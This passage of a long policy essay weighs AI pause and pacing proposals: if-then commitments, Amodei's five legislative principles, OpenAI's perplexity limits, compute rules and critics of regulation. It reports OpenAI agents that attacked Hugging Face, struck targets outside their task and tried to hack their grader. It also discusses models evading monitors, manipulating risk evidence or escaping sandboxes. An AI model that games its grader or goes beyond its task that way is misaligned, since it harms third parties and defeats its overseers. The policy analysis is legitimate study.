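| *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* | AI development by companies | When safety researchers agree on safeguards and companies have implemented them |

These conditions answer Hubinger's challenge only in part, because none includes a definitive test of whether developers have met it. Researchers disagree so much about alignment that requiring consensus could prolong a pause indefinitely. PauseAI accepts this, and says that if the problem proves unsolvable, nobody should ever train such systems.

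*Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical" pause that begins just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the best models to study, and lasts as long as the developer's lead. This timing makes the best use of a limited pause, but it depends on someone recognising the last safe moment. Anyone who takes the no-warning argument seriously will want to start much earlier, even though some of the pause will then be less useful.

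### Carlsmith's middle position

Carlsmith favours restraint in principle and criticises people who admit that survival might require a slowdown but rule one out. If survival does require one, he writes, their position amounts to "our plan is to die". He thinks the hard question is whether restraint can work in practice, especially between countries.

He argues that rivals may have less reason to race than they assume. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is also rushing, but raises it by 40 points if the rival is going slowly. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each side has good reason to go slowly as long as the other does. This reasoning fails if one side does not believe in the danger, because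 that side will rush whatever the other does.

Carlsmith doubts long pauses mainly because algorithms are much harder to monitor than large data centres. He cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or speed up if AI did the research. He thinks a large coalition could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he is far less hopeful about decades. He also expects the first few years of a pause to be the most valuable for alignment research.

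Restraint could also do harm, because a body strong enough to stop AI projects around the world might concentrate power dangerously, and democracies might lose their lead to authoritarian states. Carlsmith therefore accepts that it could become right to proceed despite a significant risk of misalignment. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan for companies to scale towards superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, which resembles the stepwise restraint Carlsmith favours.

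## The case for outside rules and a coordinated pace

A company may lose its place at the frontier if it promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do, but it may never stop if it waits for them to stop first. Supporters of outside rules want a government, or an agreement among all the leading companies, to set the conditions for everyone. Leading AI developers increasingly agreed by July 2026 that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that no company could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

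Most of them want pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies would keep training new models, but more slowly or only up to agreed limits.

### From an option to a plan

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published a report on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In a passage that the software developer Manton Reece quotes in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), the company argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on frontier AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes this as a call for the major laboratories to slow down or pause, but in the quoted passage Anthropic argues only for having the option to do so.

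Fudan University also points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public a few days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Reece thought it convenient that a company with billions of dollars coming in would suggest that its competitors stop. This possible conflict of interest is a good reason to care who would control a pause, but it does little to show that the world is better off without the ability to pause.

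Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta made a similar request on 28 July in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) gives an early count of signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later put the number at 1,324. According to Fortune, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.

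The Decoder noted that the signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause. One signatory, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's.

The main reason to prepare early is that an agreement may take longer to negotiate than a warning would allow. If negotiations take two years and a clear warning would come six months before the danger, they have to begin a year and a half before the warning. Preparing also commits nobody to slowing down, so people who doubt the danger can support it, though they may later refuse to use the tools they helped build.

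In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the OpenAI agents that had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

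His plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same in a reply that Reece quotes in *Pacing the frontier* (2026). An agreement between companies is harder. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

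### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined legislation for frontier developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and other accounts describe five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** a company would assess the risks whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
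- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** every frontier developer would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** for an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work.
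- **Pacing:** a model could not pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety.

Anthropic's leaders now judge their own safety arguments, but Amodei's proposal would let a government agency overrule them. He gives no values for the capability thresholds and would leave those to a qualified agency. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

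The waiting period is the most specific of the five, and it would delay progress by less than its own length. Suppose a company's present model doubles the speed of its researchers, a new model would quadruple it, and building the next one would take unaided researchers 24 months. With the new model, they finish in six months. If they must wait 90 days before using it, they complete six months' worth of work at double speed during the wait, then need four and a half months for the remaining 18, so the next model arrives six weeks later. If the new model multiplied their speed by ten, the same wait would delay them by about ten weeks, so the rule slows a sudden acceleration more than steady progress.

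Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports more detailed modelling of the proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that a wait of this length, starting in January 2027, would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the modelling generously applies the wait to every small improvement, which lengthens the estimated delay. If the rule covered only "significantly" better models, a company could avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count.

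Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and has put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if continued, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that the wait he proposes would add much less time than that unless the agency in charge lengthened it substantially. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

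### OpenAI's limits relative to people

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of Amodei's proposal. It calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern a particular danger, but Altman and Brockman would limit even a perfectly aligned AI, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

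They would also require companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would focus on monitorability, roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

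They do not say who would enforce the standards, although they admit that interpreting them will require judgement. If each company judges for itself, the proposal has the same weakness as the existing safety frameworks. In a separate post, Altman and Pachocki called for an international body that could slow development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*.

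### Measuring the pace

A common limit needs a measure that every company can report. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower perplexity means better prediction. In pretraining, the first main stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). If it always gives the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, and if that probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4.

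Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss:

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to one with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68, but he does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

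The best argument for Pachocki's measure is that a capability evaluation can only catch an ability that someone thought to test for, whereas a limit of, say, 0.7 would stop companies before they reached the unknown range. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he has not proposed a number or a date for the first limit.

Mint's *Explained* quotes four problems he acknowledges. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about, and it leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, so near that limit a tiny improvement in the score might mean a large jump in intelligence.

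The omission of later training is the most serious of these. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compares the loss of OpenAI's models with their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures:

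| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. OpenAI's own graph points to the same problem over a longer period. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), observes that GPT-5.2 scored only slightly better on this measure than GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

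Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to raise its score in ways its developer did not intend. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train models.

Companies could manipulate the score as well. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party applied it, since a flawed standard could improve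 over time.

The case against measuring the pace by training compute has also grown stronger. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), which reports remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. McCandlish attributes much of recent progress to better algorithms and warns that a legal threshold of 10^26 misses some very capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 instead, although McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals'.

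The disclosure also casts doubt on treaties that rely on monitoring large data centres. In an online comment, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) argues that unmonitored groups of chips may soon be large enough to train dangerous models, if they are not already.

Another approach is to limit the share of its computing power that a company spends on making models more capable. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), that share falls from 66 to 20 percent, and 51 percent goes to serving customers. Each company would log what its chips were doing, and auditors would check the logs. Dean and Larsen think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. The limit would also slow reinforcement learning and research on algorithms, but someone would have to decide which research counts as safety work.

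Kaplan wants to combine several measures: capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game than perplexity alone, but it would also be harder to base a limit on, because the measures can give conflicting results.

### Law already in force

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write a safety framework and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, using risk levels they define themselves.

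Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can restrict a model's sale in Europe and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and all covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state. Each violation, including a failure to follow the framework, can bring a fine of up to $1 million, but a company may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

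The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. The signatories agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety, according to a statement by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

None of these rules gives a regulator clear power to halt a training run. Some American lawmakers want stronger rules. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, calls for clear, mandatory rules in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026). Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes another Democrat, Greg Casar, who considers Amodei's plan insufficient and wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

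### Companies as authors of their own rules

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication, objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but argues that all of Amodei's September proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and would achieve little without the threat of large fines.

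His criticism fits the September plan better than the November one, in which Amodei asks for compulsory evaluators and for the government to have the power to block models. The proposals also don't all favour Anthropic, since the lower compute threshold would probably burden it more than most of its rivals.

But the company's lobbying gives some support to Karpf's suspicion. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that became public in October would have overridden state AI laws. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argues that despite the essays, Anthropic is lobbying for minimal oversight.

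Mowshowitz supports Amodei's principles but doubts that audits would have any force. In his response to the November essay, he asks who would audit the risk reports and decide whether they were good enough. He doesn't see how to specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. He also points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its scaling policy. The state may therefore be unable to enforce the commitments that the company advertises.

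An audit constrains a company only if a bad result leads to something the company wants to avoid. If an auditor finds a model's safeguards inadequate and the company only has to publish that finding, it can release the model anyway and accept the criticism. If the company needs the auditor's approval before release, it has to improve the safeguards first. Amodei's proposal to let the agency block models would create such a consequence, provided the agency had the staff and independence to use that power.

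### A trigger the company cannot rewrite

A legal trigger mainly improves the response to danger. In the earlier example, companies A and B each continued because they expected the other to. A law that stops both removes that reason and the 11 percent risk they created together. Neither company can cancel the law when it becomes burdensome, the way Anthropic cancelled its promise to pause.

A law helps much less with detection. Compulsory tests and incident reports would let a regulator see what is happening across all companies, but companies can't run a test that nobody knows how to design. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detecting danger in time was 80 percent, so the plan would still fail 20 percent of the time even if a law made the response perfect.

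The burden of proof also matters during Karnofsky's grey zone, when nobody can prove either safety or danger. Almost every model from that period will go ahead if the regulator has to prove danger, and almost none will if the developer has to prove safety. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable risk", which leaves open who has to prove the risk. Lifland expects disputed judgement calls however the rule is worded, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies.

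Governments can misuse such a power, too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns it did not define, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would protect companies from abuse but could slow the regulator when a danger is urgent.

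A national law does not bind foreign companies, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this matters less than many people assume. Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so on this view the United States could regulate alone for a while and probably keep its lead. Lifland wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and thinks this would probably require an agreement with China.

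## The case for continuing without a promise to slow down

David Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join such an agreement, and that American companies can slow down without a treaty or a law. Sacks was President Trump's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He is one of many politicians, businesspeople and scientists who oppose formal commitments to slow down. Some think the severe risks are imaginary, while others accept the risks but expect conditions on development to do more harm than good. Most of their arguments apply only to certain kinds of conditions.

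### The White House and its former adviser

When Amodei called for a slower pace in September and Altman agreed, Sacks told them to "go ahead". In the Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*, he points out that their companies are the frontier, so they can slow down whenever they think their unreleased models are too dangerous. But he objected to what they wanted in return. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and for an approval process that would override product liability.

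The next day Sacks told CBS News, "If you can't control it, then don't do it", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Taken literally, this is an if-then commitment without a test or anyone to check it. Sacks doesn't oppose slowing down, but he wants each company to decide for itself whether to slow down and to bear the consequences.

On 14 September, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. He also said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) notes that it was unclear which rules he meant.

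Trump's position then moved back and forth. On 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, but the same day he announced the voluntary accord and praised the companies' "self-policing", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*. In November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US in "a deep second position" behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026).

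Ten days later he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the phrase as "globalist regulation" instead. With that wording, he would be opposing only international rules, and the United States could still regulate AI at home.

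Sacks became more alarmed about regulation. By November he expected the Democrats, who had just won Congress, to create a federal department that approves models, and he thought this would end in "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). This is a good objection to a regulator that can block a model for any reason, but a weaker one to a regulator that may consider only specific dangers, such as weapons advice. The government also already has broad discretion. When the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June, Anthropic says it got about 90 minutes' warning and no specifics. Sacks defended the administration the next day.

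### The lead over China

In June, Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that overregulation could lose it (Moriarty, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would "lose the race to China" if Congress rushed to regulate, TheWrap reported. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, advised companies to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

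The length of a slowdown mostly determines how much of its lead the United States would lose. If the lead is six months and China keeps its pace, a six-week delay would leave four and a half months. A two-year national pause would put the United States 18 months behind, assuming Chinese companies could keep up their pace without new American models to learn from.

The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* quotes Amodei's reply that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage. This is true if the slower pace still matches China's, but otherwise the lead over China shrinks every month.

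Trump says the AI race will have a winner and a loser and no "second place", according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). That would be true only if one side could gain a permanent lead, most obviously by building an AI that improves itself so quickly that no rival can ever catch up. According to Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, even this is unlikely to settle the race, because competitors would probably follow within a month or two.

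The argument also fits badly with the claim that the dangers are speculative. If AI is powerful enough for a few months' lead to decide the future, it is powerful enough to need safeguards. People who see AI as an ordinary technology have little reason to think such a lead would matter that much. A more modest version of the argument still holds, since a lead can have military or economic value even if nobody ever wins outright.

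The China argument is therefore strong against a long pause by one country. It is weak against a condition like Anthropic's, which lapses when the lead is gone, or against an agreement that includes China. The American and Chinese governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything because America was ahead.

### Rules that protect the leaders

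Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means that an industry's dominant companies shape its rules to suit themselves. De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026) reports that LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, worries more about regulatory capture than about extinction. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Amodei that a small group of commercially aligned companies must not write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

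Compliance can hurt small companies more because much of its cost is fixed. An annual bill of $50 million is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but half the revenue of one that takes in $100 million. Sacks also expects long queues for approval, and calls the idea a "DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences. A company already selling a popular model can survive a long queue more easily than a newcomer with nothing to sell.

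Trump made almost the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would drive the industry's leaders "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two complaints probably apply to different rules. An expensive approval process for every model would favour large companies, while a limit on capability would restrict the leaders first and let others catch up. Exempting small developers would reduce the unfairness, but they can have dangerous models too.

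The critics have interests of their own. LeCun has founded a company that works on a different kind of AI, and Gomez competes with the companies he criticises. Trump has spent millions of dollars on shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*. Motives don't determine whether a rule is good, but they are a reason not to let leading companies write it alone. A company that promises only to stop its own development places no burden on its rivals, so the charge of capture doesn't apply to such a promise.

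### Liability and the market

Sacks thinks AI companies already have good reasons to be careful. They face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, he argues, it was good business to trade some power for reliability. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gives this some support when he says that people need agents they can trust and that Meta is rapidly increasing the share of its work that goes into alignment.

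The European Union is strengthening this kind of incentive. From 9 December 2026, it treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, Constantin reports. This means a company pays for the damage a defective product causes even if the company was not careless.

Liability has an advantage over capability thresholds because nobody has to predict the danger in advance. The company, which knows its model best, decides how to prevent harm. But liability gives companies too little incentive to prevent the largest harms. Take a company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 percent risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. It therefore has a financial reason to spend at most a tenth of what prevention is worth to everyone else. Product liability is also hard to apply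 to a model that escapes before the company has sold it.

The Hugging Face attack is evidence against relying on these incentives alone, since OpenAI already faced them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun calls the incidents "totally preventable" and blames "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes (closed environments for running AI). If he is right, OpenAI had a strong reason to build a better sandbox and still didn't. This supports requiring companies to show that containment works before they run such agents.

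A government can hold companies liable and also set conditions on AI development. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology regulation at Oxford, lists holding companies responsible as one way to promote a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sacks rightly objects to an approval process that overrides liability, but lawmakers can avoid this problem by keeping companies liable for approved models.

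### Computing power that piles up during a pause

Some people who take the risks seriously oppose a pause because of the compute overhang, the jump in progress that could follow once companies can train on all the better chips made in the meantime.

Suppose the computation a company can afford doubles every year. Without a pause, the computation used to train its models grows from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8 over three years, and researchers can look for problems at every step. After a three-year pause, the company can go from 1 to 8 at once. If models become dangerous at 5, the company that kept going will have studied a model at 4 before crossing that threshold, while the company that paused will have studied nothing larger than 1.

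The argument assumes that chipmakers keep improving their products and companies keep buying them during the pause. This is likely over six months, because companies also need chips to serve customers, but a long ban would reduce demand. The argument also assumes that the restrictions end all at once, because companies that had to stop and test after each doubling would go through the steps they would otherwise skip. Finally, it assumes that safety research during the pause doesn't make up for the larger jump.

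The argument also depends on computing power being the main obstacle to progress. Kaplan's disclosure that some frontier Claude models needed relatively little computation suggests that algorithms matter at least as much. But this does not make a pause safe, because researchers may keep finding better algorithms during the pause and apply them at full scale only when it ends.

The argument favours gradual pacing. It hardly applies when one company stops alone, because its rivals keep training larger models that people can study.

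### The price of waiting

Trump calls AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History". Altman, who supports pacing, accepts that safety cases and monitoring have significant costs and will make progress slower than it could be.

Delay may also cause deaths. *Pause For Thought* compares a cautious AI regulator with the American drug regulator, whose approved medicines are mostly safe but whose expensive process, by its account, causes hundreds of thousands of deaths through unnecessary delay. A regulator has a reason to err toward delay, because the public will blame it for a harmful product but may never hear of a cure that came late.

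Carlsmith uses an estimate of 60 million lives a year, which assumes that superintelligence would end death. On the more modest assumption that new AI would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, an 18-month pause would lead to 900,000 more deaths, a terrible loss if the danger is imaginary. But this is only about 0.011 percent of the world's population, so the pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about a hundredth of a percentage point.

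A short delay may cost the economy less than Trump implies. Mainstream businesses are adopting AI slowly and few can make full use of the best models, according to Mint, so most would lose little if the next model came a few months late. A delay could matter more in medical research, where scientists might use a better model immediately.

These losses are a reason to avoid long delays and overcautious regulators, but they justify rejecting every condition only if the risk is so small that almost any delay would do more harm than good.

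### If the danger never appears

Many scientific sceptics think the risk is too speculative to weigh in this way. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, and that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They list essays on both points in *At a glance*. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being anything like a separate species. If they are right about thresholds, no capability level would be a good trigger for an if-then promise.

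The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. He says that any system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that each generation of models is more intelligent in the ordinary sense of the word and that at some point one will surpass humans. Pinker's point about experiments is a good reason to expect slow progress in fields such as biology, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where an AI can try thousands of approaches on a computer.

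The AI researcher Nathan Lambert told ChinaTalk that it is "a very, very big jump" from the recent hacks to human extinction, and that banks are good at reversing fraud. But many safety frameworks also cover disasters far less severe than extinction, including large cyberattacks.

Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises the sceptics' most important dispute, which is about whether AI will rapidly improve itself. The writer Ramez Naam argues that AI can automate only short pieces of research and that further progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also find that each unit of progress is getting more expensive. But METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Both sides could be right, because AI could speed up research a lot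 and still run into diminishing returns before an intelligence explosion.

Narayanan (2026) leaves room for this possibility. In July, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research and considers this essential for keeping control. In a separate note, he calls fully closed-loop self-improvement a more important and tractable target for regulation than thresholds based on computation or harm. So one of the best-known sceptics, who objects to the usual conditions, would accept one on self-improvement.

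Defenders of if-then commitments can also reply that a promise is a small burden if the feared ability never appears, because the company pays for tests and some precautions but never has to stop. This is true only if false alarms are rare. If a test has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly causing a six-month halt, the company loses an average of about nine days a year. At 50 percent, it loses an average of three months a year, and a sceptic has good reason to refuse the promise.

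False alarms are a realistic worry, since Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections without proof that its model was dangerous. But it kept selling the model with the added safeguards, which cost much less than a halt would have. A sceptic who rejects even a promise that works like this has to be nearly certain that the danger won't appear. LeCun, with his "zero concerns", comes closest to that certainty.

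## Is present risk low, and how could that be shown?

LeCun and Anthropic both think today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. LeCun expects no such danger from later models either, so he has no need to keep checking. Anthropic does expect later models to pose that danger, and its case for continuing depends on showing that each new model is still safe enough.

### Unable, prevented or unwilling

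A developer can argue that a model poses little risk because it can't cause the harm in question, because safeguards would stop it, or because it has no tendency to try. A bank might likewise judge that a new clerk is unlikely to steal because he can't open the vault, because guards are watching him, or because he is honest.

According to miclchen in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, the simplest argument that risk is low is inability, meaning that the model can't carry out the steps needed to cause a disaster. This argument doesn't require trusting the model or its safeguards. But developers are working hard to remove this inability, because the skills that make a model valuable, such as working alone for long periods and finding flaws in software, are also the ones it would need to do serious harm.

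A low estimate of risk can depend heavily on a model's inability to act unnoticed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 6 percent chance that a model is severely misaligned, a 10 percent chance that it can act on its aims without anyone noticing, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail if it tries. The chance of disaster is then 0.24 percent (0.06 × 0.1 × 0.4), or about 1 in 400. If the next model can certainly act unnoticed, the chance rises to 2.4 percent, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse. The real increase would probably be larger, because a more capable model is also better at getting around safeguards.

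Under Anthropic's scaling policy, the argument for safety can "rely heavily on capability limitations" when sabotage by a model first becomes plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer also has to restrict what the model can access, monitor its behaviour, and provide evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. Once AI can automate research, it may also do much of the work behind the risk assessment, so analysts have to consider that the models may have manipulated the evidence.

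Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk from biological weapons is low because its models are unable to help make them. It now has to rely on filters to keep that risk low. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Amodei says that the company has seen "concerning results" in trials of how much its models help people, and has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons. Amodei wants the filters to catch almost all such misuse, and accepts that they also block a good deal of legitimate biology.

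A risk rating can be too favorable if it counts on a safeguard that is partly missing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months without the bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company's February rating had counted on these filters, and it had not noticed the gap before. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that the company retroactively worsened its rating for weapons of known kinds. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, and the size of the gap doesn't mean that any of them wanted a weapon.

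### From claim to conclusion in Anthropic's August report

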